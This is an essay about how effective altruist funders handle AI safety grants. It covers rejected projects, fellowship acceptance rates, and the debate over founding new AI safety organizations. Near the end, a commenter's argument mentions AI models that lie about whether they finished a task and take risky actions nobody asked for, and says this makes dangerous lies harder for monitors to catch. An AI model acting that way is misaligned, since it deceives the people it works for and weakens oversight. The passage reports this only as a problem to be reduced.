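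A funder could be more cautious than its reviewers because of how it combines their scores. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked experienced biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with different sets of scores. The researchers would accept a slightly lower average for more disagreement among reviewers, while NIH relies mainly on the average. Using the preferences of the researchers who knew the subject best would change about 10% of funding decisions.

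Their preference may not lead to better choices. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, followed 10,625 papers rejected by a computer science conference to see which ones it should have accepted if it had 10% more places. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer later attracted about as many citations as papers picked by lottery. Papers with the next-highest average scores did better, ranking 7.75 percentile points above those with one enthusiastic reviewer.

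This is a warning for funds that let one enthusiastic evaluator approve a grant. A fund that wants to miss fewer good projects might do better to lower its bar slightly and fund the runners-up. But Wang studied average citations, and hits-based giving depends on a few extreme successes, which an average can hide. Wang could trace later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

### What effective altruist funders have checked

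When effective altruists have checked their past funding decisions, they have mostly looked at the grants they made. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched the internet for the results of 23 grants worth $803,650 in total. He judged that 11 had done at least as well as expected, three had fallen short of hopes and three had failed. He found too little public information to judge the other six, which received 36% of the money. One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who made videos about AI alignment. His average view count rose from about 20,000 to 107,000.

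Sempere described the overall success rate as 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing, though he thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. He had no category for harm, so a skillful campaign for a bad policy could have counted as a success. He also kept most of his assessments private, partly to avoid hurting grantees who had taken a worthwhile risk and failed, so even errors of commission can stay out of public view.

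Much less information is available about refusals. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, used fictional projects to show how the fund's bar would fall as donations rose. With only $100,000 to spend over six months, the fund might still have paid $40,000 for a fellowship for a senior contractor at an AI safety institution. Later that year, the fund published disguised versions of applications it had narrowly rejected, including one for $40,000 to spend six months working on AI governance in Washington. It had rejected these because it was short of money, so they show little about the harm done by caution. The fund does not appear to have reported what happened to the applicants.

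Other funders' decisions sometimes offer a clue to whether a rejection was a mistake. The Unjournal organizes public evaluations of research. Its *Unsuccessful applications* lists the FTX Future Fund, the Sloan Foundation, and an FTX regranting program run by Clearer Thinking. Its *Grants and proposals* records support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and, for a later project, EA Funds. This support does not prove that The Unjournal's evaluations improved anyone's decisions. There is also no sign that the funders who rejected it feared harm. They may have ranked it below other applicants.

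### Measuring omissions

A funder could record why it refused each project and ask the applicant a year or two later what happened. Separate codes for weak plans, lack of money, legal trouble and feared harm would show which kind of refusal most often stopped something useful. A Brookings (2023) proposal for reforming NIH similarly recommends using the agency's records of all applications, including unsuccessful ones. But NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect their confidentiality. A small fund could keep such scores without names.

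A funder that follows up on the projects it refused can assess only those that went ahead. These are probably better than average, because another funder chose them or their founders could afford to continue. To learn what the abandoned projects might have achieved, the funder has to support some projects that it would normally refuse.

Extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act allowed NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to fund 165 grants below its usual cutoff. This wasn't planned as an experiment, but Wang reports that researchers compared these grants with 458 above the cutoff and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar. The Long-Term Future Fund's funding bar also moved with its donations, so a similar comparison might be possible for its grants.

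A lottery would give a clearer answer. The fund would approve the strongest applications, reject the weakest and draw lots among those near the threshold. Two years later, someone who did not know the results of the draw would assess both the winners and the losers. New Zealand's Health Research Council already funds some research by ballot after reviewers have screened the applications. A lottery need not make decisions much less accurate, because those near the threshold already depend partly on who reviews the proposal. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59% of funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers.

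Suppose a fund chose by lottery among projects near its funding threshold, and 30% of the funded projects produced something valuable, compared with 10% of those not selected. The fund would need about 60 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fund the size of the Long-Term Future Fund could probably collect enough cases within a few years.

Rare harms are harder to measure with a lottery. If one project in 50 did serious harm, there would be a 30% chance that none of the 60 funded projects would. The fund should also leave out of the lottery any proposal that might cause irreversible damage, such as one to publish a dangerous biological method. A lottery can therefore measure what is lost by refusing ordinary projects near the funding threshold much better than what is lost by refusing the most frightening ones.

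### Harms that nobody notices

Defenders of caution can reply that some errors of commission are also invisible, especially in fragile fields. A congressional aide who has had a bad meeting may stop answering emails from people worried about AI. A founder may drop a good plan because a weaker group has already announced one. Neither is likely to complain to the funder, who may go on thinking the grant was harmless.

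Even a field with good measurements can overlook a whole kind of harm. In the title of a December 2024 post, Vasco Grilo asks whether GiveWell's grants did harm by increasing factory farming. The post is on the EA Forum's reading list on *Accidental harm*. GiveWell is known for demanding strong evidence, but a trial that measures how many human lives a program saves will not measure the program's effects on farm animals.

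A funder therefore cannot assume that its worst mistakes are all omissions just because it has seen few harmful grants. Still, funded projects affect people whom an evaluator can question. The evaluator could ask officials, in confidence, which AI safety groups had made them less willing to listen, or ask founders whether an existing group had discouraged them. Sempere relied on internet searches and consulted few people, so he would probably have missed both kinds of harm.

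## Evidence that people were discouraged

People discouraged by the warnings are hard to find because founders rarely announce that they have dropped a plan. People rejected for a job, a grant or a training place are much easier to find, because some of them write about it and some organizations publish their numbers. But these rejections don't by themselves show that anyone was worried about harm, since a program with 40 places and 1,000 applicants has to turn most of them away even if it expects none of them to do harm.

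The field may have lost people in four ways:

- A warning kept them from trying to start anything.
- They had a plan, and an adviser or funder told them not to go ahead.
- They applied for something that had too few places.
- They gave up after several refusals.

The warnings about downside risk directly discouraged only people who never tried because of them and people who dropped a plan on someone's advice. Nearly all the published figures, however, are about the shortage of places.

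### People who never tried

Kulveit's testimony is the most credible because he was arguing for caution at the time and had little reason to exaggerate the harm it did. His 2019 post, *How x-risk projects are different from startups*, urged funders to worry about "anti-unicorns", projects that do great harm. In the comments, he wrote that people had at some point simplified the worry about harmful projects to "do not start projects, they fail and it is dangerous". He called this wrong and said the movement had lost something of value because of it. He did not name any project that was never started as a result, or estimate how many there were.

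Kulveit thought the mood was already changing. He said an early enthusiasm for recruiting people and starting projects, which he also considered a problem, had given way to a period when few projects started. He expected many more soon, and denied that people were still giving the risk too much weight. One reply in the thread said that people might have given the risk too much weight before, but that many now gave it too little. Its writer found that many wanted to move fast and few had a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a plan could go wrong. The commenter who had raised the question still thought people worried too much. None of them offered figures, and they may have been describing different groups of people.

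After contacting people herself, Melchin of the EA Meta Fund wrote in the comments on *EA is vetting-constrained* that not many movement-building projects seemed to be starting, though she thought other areas were different. Her impression fits Kulveit's account, but she did not say why, and fear of doing harm is only one possible reason.

Some able people also hold back without any warning about harm. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Muehlhauser estimated that 26% of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's work tests, and three of the five people it hired, might not have applied without the organization's encouragement. He counted anyone he thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying without it, so the real numbers could be much smaller. If strong candidates for a salaried job need encouragement, a discouraging article could plausibly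 stop a good founder.

No one has published a count of the projects that people abandoned because of warnings about downside risk. 80,000 Hours, which has advised thousands of people individually, could attempt one by recording who arrives with a plan for a project and asking a year later what became of it. This would miss readers who dropped an idea without speaking to anyone. It would also need a comparison group, because many people who think of starting an organization never do, even without a warning.

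### Advice not to go ahead

The evidence about people advised against their plans is a handful of cases. One person told Orpheus not to go to Washington, but he went anyway. Elmore built PauseAI US without Open Philanthropy's support. The founder who deferred to a group of experts, some of whom were worried, is the clearest case of someone giving up a project because others feared harm. Hilton's five rejected policy applicants are harder to classify, because the Long-Term Future Fund also doubted that such projects would achieve much.

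These cases probably overrepresent people who carried on, because someone who took the advice and kept her old job has less to write about than someone who ignored it and then met 50 congressional staff.

The closest available figure for how many people were discouraged is the Long-Term Future Fund manager's estimate that concern about significant harm affected fewer than 10% of the fund's decisions. Converting this to a number of people would require knowing how many applications the fund considered, and the estimate excludes everyone who never applied.

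Funders can be both cautious and short of time. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical AI safety research. Commenting on Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), she wrote that Open Philanthropy had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to change careers or do a doctorate. She said that new organizations often led to "complications", particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced, but did not say whether these included harm to the world or just extra work for the funder. She also had no staff yet, had put off open calls for applications because she could not have kept up with them, and had not had time to form a clear policy on new organizations. A founder she turned down could not have told how much of the refusal was due to caution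 and how much to her workload.

Five years after 80,000 Hours published its guide, another commenter on Hobbhahn's post was still warning of downside risks. The commenter argued that more independent organizations would mean more leaks of dangerous information, more accidental progress in AI capabilities and more conflict, so new groups should work under existing ones. The warning did not deter everyone, since two people in the same discussion were openly looking for money to start or continue a research group.

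### Too few places

In 2019 someone with medical training from Germany published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* under a pseudonym. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. In 12 months the writer applied for 20 positions in longtermist research, grantmaking and movement-building, spent about 300 hours on the applications, and received no offer. Five applications reached what was or seemed to be the final stage. Three of the others ended because the writer dropped out, one employer decided not to hire anyone, and another never replied.

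The list gives the stage at which each application ended but not the employer's reason. Nothing in it suggests that anyone feared the writer would do harm. It is also an extreme case, because people are more likely to post about 20 failures than about two. One commenter who had spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 received three offers from seven applications, including one for a research post at Oxford.

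Muehlhauser described the same shortage from the employer's side. More than a hundred applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2018 round had very strong résumés and seemed committed to its mission. The organization tried out 12 people for three months and hired five in all. He explained that much of the work was new and poorly defined, that the organization lacked training materials, and that it usually took about two months of working with someone to judge whether they suited the job. A funder with no fear of accidental harm could have faced all of these limits on management.

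CEA's *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (2022) covers 12 vacancies from January 2021 to April 2022, which received an average of 54 applications each. CEA hired seven people for the seven jobs it was actively trying to fill and no one for the other five, which it had advertised only to collect expressions of interest.

More recent figures come mostly from programs that train people for AI safety work. MATS, one of the best known, places fellows with experienced researchers for several months. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) and Pivotal run research fellowships, and SPAR matches part-time volunteers with mentors online. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) says that it took more people than planned because the applications were so good. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* gives rates of 1 to 5% as normal for many AI safety programs, and Pivotal put its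 own at around 3% in 2026. The rates for SPAR and for ERA's latest round are secondhand, from yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. The table also includes the two grantmakers for movement-building projects that have reported rates:

| Where people applied | When | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| EA Meta Fund (grants) | 2019 | about 25% |
| CEA (seven main jobs) | 2021–22 | 1.9% |
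| ERA | 2023 | 4.9% (31 of 631) |
| Meta Charity Funders (grants) | 2023 | 5.9% (6 of 101) |
| MATS | summer 2025 | about 7% (98 of 1,454) |
| SPAR | fall 2025 | about 18% |
| Pivotal | late 2025 | about 3.5% |
| ERA | winter 2025–26 | about 1% |
| MATS | summer 2026 | 5.7% (126 of 2,203) |

Low acceptance rates like these are very weak evidence of caution. CEA compared its search for a product manager with data on similar jobs at fast-growing technology companies. Those companies made offers to about 8 or 9% of applicants, while CEA made one offer from 52 applicants. The companies' rates were also low, presumably for reasons unrelated to protecting a fragile field. A commenter concluded that CEA was much more selective, but CEA's Ben replied that the number of applicants depends heavily on advertising. When CEA next looked for a product manager, the job appeared on outside job boards and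 drew 113 applicants, though he said the hiring bar had hardly changed. One hire from that round would roughly halve the acceptance rate, even if CEA had become no more cautious.

The rates also count applications, not people. Yeedrag spent about 63 hours applying to seven programs. MATS and another program rejected yeedrag, but ERA, which has a much lower acceptance rate, accepted them, as did SPAR and the Astra fellowship. SPAR had first sent a rejection by mistake, and yeedrag got in only because two mentors asked what had happened. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), another applicant describes rejections from Astra, an OpenAI fellowship and eight of the nine MATS research groups they applied to, before the ninth accepted them. Both applicants found a place, but each counts as a rejection in more than one program's figures.

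Chance probably plays a large part in who gets into MATS. According to MATS (2026), application materials explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of its fellows. Coding test scores helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to their later ratings. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, so the test may still be useful for ruling out the weakest applicants. Even so, some applicants it rejected would probably have done as well as some it admitted.

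Applications to MATS have nearly doubled over five rounds. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications in the first of those rounds and 2,210 in summer 2026. This makes it hard to argue that warnings have frightened newcomers away from AI safety in general, but it doesn't show that newcomers are equally willing to start organizations. Some applicants may even have applied because 80,000 Hours told them to get supervised experience first, in which case the warnings have made the shortage of places slightly worse.

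### Hobbhahn's guess

Hobbhahn had recently founded an AI safety organization, Apollo Research, and wanted others to start more. He guessed that for every available place, the field had two people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and 20 who could do so within half a year if they had decent mentoring.

He said he had no "solid methodology" and hoped someone else would make a proper estimate. He relied on his impressions of his own unfinished hiring round, people rejected by MATS and other programs, and applicants turned down by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He had also talked to people who were hiring. He did not publish the underlying numbers because some of the information was private, and he warned readers that he was biased as a founder.

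Someone who combines impressions from several employers can easily count the same people more than once. Suppose five programs have 20 places each, and the same 100 suitable people apply to all five. Each program sees five suitable applicants for every place and reports a serious shortage of places, even though the five programs together have enough for everyone. Hobbhahn did not say whether he had allowed for this.

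MATS has since published figures that permit a rough check. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, of whom 126 received offers:

| Who counts as usable | Applicants | For each offer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors ranked them as people they would take | 189 | 1.5 |
| Mentors gave them a work test or interview | 519 | 4 |
| They qualified to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 6 |
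| They passed the first screen | 1,991 | 16 |

The ratios run from 1.5 to 16, close to Hobbhahn's range, and they too depend almost entirely on the standard chosen. The agreement may be partly luck, because Hobbhahn was guessing about the whole field in 2023, mostly about full-time jobs, while these ratios come from a single training program, MATS, three years later. Its first screen removed only applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, so 16 is surely too high if one counts only people who could soon do useful work. The lowest ratio may be too low, because mentors with one or two places have little reason to rank everyone they would be happy to take.

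A commenter on Hobbhahn's post asked why some AI safety jobs paid so much if suitable people were so plentiful. Employers may have been competing for the few who needed no training, which would support the lower end of Hobbhahn's range.

Even an exact ratio could not show that warnings had discouraged anyone. Hobbhahn listed four possible causes of the shortage: less money after FTX's collapse, few good projects to fund, few people able to start organizations, and funders who had become conservative because earlier risky grants, such as the one to OpenAI, had disappointed them. Only the last involves caution, and he did not say how much it contributed.

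### People who gave up

Repeated rejections can drive people out of a field even if none of them has anything to do with harm. In 2023, a machine-learning engineer and former team lead who had spent a year and a half on independent AI safety research commented on Hobbhahn's post that many organizations had rejected him. He was tired of working alone and was considering a part-time job in ordinary machine learning. He later added that the post had connected him with a good position. Without that connection, he might have cut back his safety work, and nobody would have recorded why.

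*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) warns that rejection can lead people to leave AI safety entirely, but gives no figure for how many do. It draws on rejection letters collected from more than 20 organizations, many of which sent the same letter to everyone, including near misses who would have got in if there had been more room. Almost all the letters encouraged people to apply again, and they commonly recommended introductory courses and publishing work in public, which is nearly the opposite of telling newcomers to hold back.

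Long odds can put people off before anyone has refused them. Pivotal worried that promising people would see its 3.5% acceptance rate and not apply, so it published a calculator. In one of its examples, a student has a 2% chance of getting in. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in other benefits to her, and she would otherwise earn £3,000. Applying takes four hours, which she values at £80 in total, and Pivotal adds £10 for what she learns from the attempt:

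0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) + 10 − 80 = £180

She should therefore apply. The person whose discouragement had prompted the post was not fully convinced. He was already submitting as many applications as he had energy for, so each one with poor odds took the place of one with better odds, and every rejection made it harder to continue. *On failing to get EA jobs* suggested reducing this burden by keeping the first stage short, since a program that advances only 10% of applicants wastes the time of the other 90%.

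Surveys of effective altruists, such as the ones Rethink Priorities ran after FTX's collapse, mostly reach people who are still involved, so they are a poor way to find people who have left. MATS's 2025 survey covered its former fellows but not the applicants it had rejected, and MATS warns that the answers came disproportionately from engaged and successful fellows.

In summer 2026, MATS waitlisted 63 people whom mentors had been willing to take. In two years, it could compare those who never got a place with the lowest-ranked people who did. If far fewer of those who missed out were working in AI safety, that would be good evidence of how many people the field loses to a shortage of places. To measure the effect of warnings, someone would have to follow people who had planned a project and compare those who were warned by advisers with similar people who weren't.

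## The arguments for and against new AI safety organizations

Hobbhahn's remedy for the shortage of places was to start more organizations that could offer people full-time jobs. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he admitted that joining an existing organization and helping it grow is normally the better choice. He thought AI safety in September 2023 was an exception, and his argument rests on four premises:

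1. Existing organizations turn away many able people.
2. They cannot grow fast enough to employ them.
3. A new group that fails costs the field little.
4. Most new groups have little chance of doing serious harm.

As a new founder himself, he was also defending his own recent choice.

Some people reject the first premise because they think a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work and already have jobs. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can predict who the exceptional people will be, and that they achieve more with a team around them. He added that the same argument could justify stopping at 500 researchers, 10,000 or a million. His point about prediction is the strongest, and it is supported by MATS's difficulty in predicting its fellows' ratings.

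### Whether existing groups could grow

Hobbhahn estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo program 400,000, so an effort on that scale would need roughly a thousand times as many. He thought a handful of existing organizations might manage tenfold growth in about four years, but he wanted it every two years, which he thought would probably require new organizations.

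The comparison with the Manhattan Project makes his target look better supported than it is, because most of the project's workers built or ran factories, and alignment research has no obvious equivalent. But the second premise, that existing groups are growing too slowly, could be true even if the field needed only a few thousand people.

A commenter doubted that new groups would grow faster than existing ones, arguing that most people who can found an organization could also manage a team in an existing one, and that large companies usually add more people than small ones. If a group of 100 and a group of four both grow by half, the first hires 50 people and the second hires two. Hobbhahn answered that existing groups were hiring too slowly for a manager to build a team as quickly as a founder could, and that they might have no use for someone with a different research plan. Another commenter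 pointed out that many people live in countries with no AI safety organization and can't or won't move.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, concluded in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that the field mainly lacked people who could lead research. He cited Redwood Research, which had shrunk partly because it could not hire or train enough research managers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long frozen hiring but took on five people as soon as a new research lead arrived.

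His examples support Hobbhahn's claim that existing groups struggle to grow, but they weaken the case for new groups as the solution, because a new group also needs a research lead. A new group adds places only if its founder would not otherwise have led a team, or if she can lead a larger team there than in an existing organization.

### Ideas, mentors and the cost of failure

Critics also told Hobbhahn that the field was short of good research plans, and that more organizations would not supply them. He thought founders could learn to lead research by doing it. A new group could spend its first year or so repeating and extending other people's work, or taking on projects that established groups wanted to hand over, and develop its own ideas later.

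He gave a similar answer to people who said the field lacked mentors. All senior researchers started out as junior ones, and some newcomers to AI safety have already managed people elsewhere. Many of the best potential mentors had comfortable jobs at large AI companies and little reason to teach beginners. More organizations would give more people jobs where they could learn to mentor.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, was much less optimistic in the comments on Kidd's later essay, *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He thought founders constantly have to judge which work is best, usually without a mentor or clear feedback, and that a group will probably be mediocre if its founder judges badly. He struggled to think of a successful group without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When someone asked whether Hobbhahn's Apollo had one, a commenter named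 its chief operating officer, but another could find no AI safety experience in that person's background. Apollo may be an exception, but one case is little evidence of how often inexperienced founders succeed.

Another commenter on Kidd's essay worried that new founders would copy existing work. The commenter argued that people who develop ideas by asking for feedback and reading funders' calls for proposals tend to start "the 5th evals company", another group testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and miss problems that nobody has noticed. Kidd replied that three or four decent-sized testing groups were not many for models with so many possible dangers. He seems right about testing, because a second group can catch what the first one missed. The objection is stronger for a group that spends a year repeating published research. Such a group is a training program, and a funder should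 judge it by how much its members learn.

Hobbhahn thought the field loses little if such a group closes. He expected that most of its staff could not otherwise have worked in AI safety, that some would have gone to teams making AI more powerful, and that they could take their new skills to another group. He suggested giving a group of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, or at most $1.5 million in total. If six out of ten groups of five failed, the failures would cost between $3 million and $9 million.

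Some people feared that new groups would employ people whom leading AI companies' safety teams could use better. Hobbhahn replied that employees are free to leave, and that those companies can tempt them with more money, status, mentoring and computing power. This is a good answer for junior staff whom the companies have already rejected, but it is less convincing for an experienced research lead, who could have spent the same two years running a productive team. The premise that little is lost when a group fails therefore holds best for groups of beginners, which Nanda also expects to fail most often.

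### One large organization or many small ones

The commenter who feared leaks and accidental progress in AI capabilities wanted new teams to be fully subordinate to existing organizations, with limited access to dangerous information. This would help with the unilateralist's curse, since a director could stop one team from publishing something that the others thought unsafe. But the director could also veto any team's work, and if she wrongly dismissed a promising idea, its supporters couldn't pursue it elsewhere.

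Another commenter once preferred to expand existing groups because they already had managers and office systems, but changed their mind after talking to people who worked in several of them. Large organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and a scandal in one team would hurt the others more directly if they all worked under the same name.

A small group can get much of the protection against leaks without a merger by limiting who sees a dangerous result and asking a trusted outsider to review a paper before publication, as Hobbhahn recommended. The case for putting a team under an established organization is strongest when the team's everyday work involves dangerous information, because an occasional outside review might come too late. A group that runs courses or studies old models has much less to gain from joining one.

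### Dilution

Dilution is the worry that a field will get worse if it grows too fast. According to Kidd's 2025 essay, an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety for this reason. By May 2023 critics were making the same argument against many training programs, and Kidd answered them for MATS in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. The critics said the programs produced more researchers than there were jobs, sent talented people into capabilities work, and filled the field with people who were naive or too deferential.

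MATS responded partly by making itself harder to get into. It paid less than an industry internship, asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety and required some background knowledge. Participants had to write down the danger they were addressing and how their research would help. MATS also pointed out that its former participants had begun to create jobs, and listed Apollo among its examples.

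Kidd went further in 2025 and wrote that he did not really understand the worry about dilution. He argued that research grants and advanced programs could keep high standards, forums could moderate weak posts, and funders could slow the field's growth if all else failed. He thought growth might not lower average quality at all, because most smart people did not yet work on AI safety. Even if it did, he expected the total amount of good research to rise. He also noted that the leading AI companies had since doubled or tripled in size each year, "apparently unconcerned by dilution".

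His point about totals is correct if newcomers don't make their colleagues less productive. Suppose 100 researchers each do 10 units of useful work, and another 100 join who each do 4. The average falls from 10 to 7, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,400. But if the original researchers have to spend more than 40% of their time training and supervising the newcomers, the total falls below 1,000.

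Other commenters were concerned that sorting through more applications takes skilled people's time, and that hurried evaluators overlook good candidates. Beginners also learn from each other, so a local group full of weak members can hold back a strong one before she reaches an advanced program. One commenter compared the problem to "Eternal September", early internet users' name for when newcomers began arriving faster than existing users could teach them the customs.

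A simple calculation shows when teaching becomes difficult. If a field grows by a factor of g each year and nobody leaves, the share of its members with less than a year's experience is

1 − 1/g

| Growth | Factor per year | Share who are new | Experienced people per newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd's figure for working researchers | 1.25 | 20% | 4 |
| Tenfold in five years | 1.58 | 37% | 1.7 |
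| Tenfold in two years (Hobbhahn's aim) | 3.16 | 68% | 0.5 |

Dilution is a weak objection to growth at the rate Kidd reports, because there are four experienced people for each newcomer and they can probably pass on what they know. It is a serious objection to the growth Hobbhahn wanted, which would leave each experienced person with about two newcomers to teach. The AI companies have coped with similar growth, but a commenter noted that they can hire mostly for skill, with less concern for motives. Kidd replied that Anthropic also finds it hard to hire people who share its mission.

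Habryka thought Kidd's plan to keep standards high would fail for another reason. People who want to join a field but can't get in will learn to look like the people it accepts, and the most determined may try to weaken its standards. This makes every interview and application less informative. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure at MATS, which had become much more selective since 2022, with technically stronger participants. Habryka answered that he would expect a falling acceptance rate if more people were trying to game the process.

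Habryka also claimed that half of recent participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd called this incorrect. Someone who had taken part in two rounds, several rounds apart, said the later one had fewer outstanding people but also fewer very weak ones. Most were very concerned about the risk, this person said, but some seemed never to have thought about it. Kidd acknowledged that many mentors now chose people mainly for their research ability, so both men may be right about what they measured. The change matters more for founders than for employees, because founders have to decide what a group works on. Kidd had made a similar distinction in his 2023 memo, writing that research staff needed to share the field's goals less closely than research leads did.

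In the same memo, Kidd used the worry about dilution to argue for new organizations. Kidd thought alignment groups should stay small because an organization loses its focus when it outgrows its research managers. If groups stay small, the field can grow only by adding more of them.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, now funds the field's growth. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, reports that past recruitment and training had "large and predictable effects" on people who now work on AI safety. Part of the evidence comes from conversations with those people. These conversations can show that the programs brought them into the field, but they would miss people who left or went to build more powerful AI.

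### Groups that may speed up AI

Hobbhahn conceded that a group could win support as a safety project and then speed up AI development. He thought most groups could not speed it up much, because an organization with less than about $50 million probably could not train a model close to the frontier.

The claim is still literally true in 2026. The groups Hobbhahn wanted to fund would have started with at most 3% of that sum, and training a frontier model has become far more expensive since he wrote. But a group can speed up AI without training such a model. It can publish a technique that larger companies adopt, or download an open-weight model such as Kimi K2 and build better agents with it. It can also sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which AI companies train their models by rewarding success. A few programmers can build one, and the AI company that buys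 it pays for the training.

A small group can also become large, as OpenAI did after spending less than Hobbhahn's threshold in 2017. Hobbhahn suggested venture capital as a source of money, but warned that investors would eventually want a product and that founders should check whether their plans were compatible with that. Grantmakers should therefore ask how much money a group has now, what it plans to publish or sell, and who will pay for its growth.

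Hobbhahn's other safeguards address these dangers better than his $50 million threshold does. He acknowledged that building agents for safety tests or studying how models work could also make AI more capable. He wanted groups to estimate their work's effects on both safety and capabilities, consult trusted outsiders and limit what they published. He also wanted funders to choose leaders who had long cared about safety and whose research was not too closely tied to capabilities. The last condition would exclude some useful work, since a group often has to build a capable agent to find out what such an agent could do.

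Habryka thought the record of AI safety founders was much worse than Hobbhahn implied. His central examples were the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, followed by Mechanize, a start-up that produces training environments. Kidd preferred examples such as Redwood, Apollo and METR. He knew of only two training-environment start-ups from the AI safety field, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety.

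By Kidd's count, just over 1% of AI safety organizations helped advance AI capabilities. But he left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which have affected AI more than most of the other 150 combined. Habryka also replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two. When Kidd named seven newer organizations that excited him, Habryka was enthusiastic about two, quite negative about one and neutral or unsure about the rest. Because Habryka is a severe critic, his strong objection to only one of them fits the view that harmful groups are uncommon, but it doesn't show how much harm the worst ones do.

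Anthropic is the hardest case, because its founders wanted to make AI safer and now run one of the companies developing it fastest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, lists support for leading AI companies, and the resulting race, among the movement's possible mistakes. Its interviewees were not a representative sample, and none came from MIRI.

Tallinn has defended his early investment in Anthropic by arguing that the company would easily have found other investors, so AI would have advanced nearly as fast without his money. The profits also let him give more to AI safety, especially in a future where AI advances quickly and safety work is most urgent. But he accepted as fair the criticism that several investors who worry about AI reason in much the same way, so each is in effect choosing for all of them. The argument that someone else would have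 invested is weaker when the other investors are relying on it too.

A commenter on Kidd's essay defended the training-environment companies on different grounds, arguing that some environments teach models to lie less and to stop taking risky actions that nobody asked for. If models no longer lied all the time about small matters, such as whether they had finished a task, a monitor could more easily spot a dangerous lie. Habryka agreed that a few environments might help, but expected most to make models more useful in general. His example was a company that trains a model to navigate Wikipedia and calls the result a safety improvement because the model makes fewer things up. A company that depends on AI developers for its income has a strong reason to build what they want, so its safety goals are a poor guide to what it will sell.

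Critics have similarly charged that MATS spends scarce charitable money training staff for rich AI companies. Kidd estimated that about 2% of its former participants worked on capabilities at leading AI companies, while 22% did safety work at for-profit companies. His figures are an adequate reply only if one thinks safety work inside those companies is useful.

In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical participant working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities research had little to do with dangerous AI, and that safety had more easy progress left to make. The estimate is plausible for typical researchers but is little help in judging an exceptional one. A commenter who had helped MIRI recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020 recalled that their clearest effect on anyone was persuading a participant to work on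 AI safety. A few months later, that person left an unrelated job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

More broadly, Kidd argued that a small start-up can hardly do much harm when so much of the economy is already trying to make AI more powerful. He made exceptions for new frontier companies and "toxic" campaign groups, and perhaps for Mechanize and Calaveras. The argument works well for a group whose research accidentally helps AI companies a little, because those companies would soon have made the same progress themselves. It doesn't cover damage to the field's reputation or its relations with governments, because nobody else is already doing that harm.

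### Open Philanthropy's answer

Hobbhahn guessed that funders would support new groups that met their standards, but did not know what those standards were. Answering for Open Philanthropy in the comments, Cotra said that it wanted to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund some new organizations, but that readers who started one should not expect to raise money from it easily.

Her reasons were Open Philanthropy's higher bar for founders and her own workload as its only specialist in technical grants. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and spent the first few months on academics who had lost FTX's support. After that, she spent much of her time renewing existing grants and considering referrals from advisers. Because Open Philanthropy had no settled policy on new research groups, she had to think through the basic questions again for each application, which made her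 more hesitant to investigate such groups at all.

Cotra said she could imagine changing her mind after more thought, so she was acknowledging that nobody had found time to settle the matter more than she was rejecting Hobbhahn's argument. For founders, the effect was much the same as a rejection. A Long-Term Future Fund manager wrote in the same discussion that most other longtermist institutions lacked either the expertise or the "gumption" to fund technical projects that Open Philanthropy had not supported. The manager expected that even with twice the donations, the Long-Term Future Fund would prioritize independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations.

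A commenter on *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator instead* thought new AI safety groups had an easier time raising money than new charities in global health or animal welfare, and pointed out that Redwood received more than $20 million from effective altruist funders in roughly its first two years. But Redwood was unusually successful at fundraising, and the commenter acknowledged that funders' standards might have risen since.

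Cotra still led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. A colleague who was building a second team later confirmed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back Open Philanthropy's technical grants. He also said that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. This supports Nanda's view that good founders are scarce. But people who had read Cotra's comment had little reason to leave their jobs and prepare a proposal, so some potential founders may have been waiting for a funder to say it wanted their projects.

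## The move to incubating and funding new AI safety organizations

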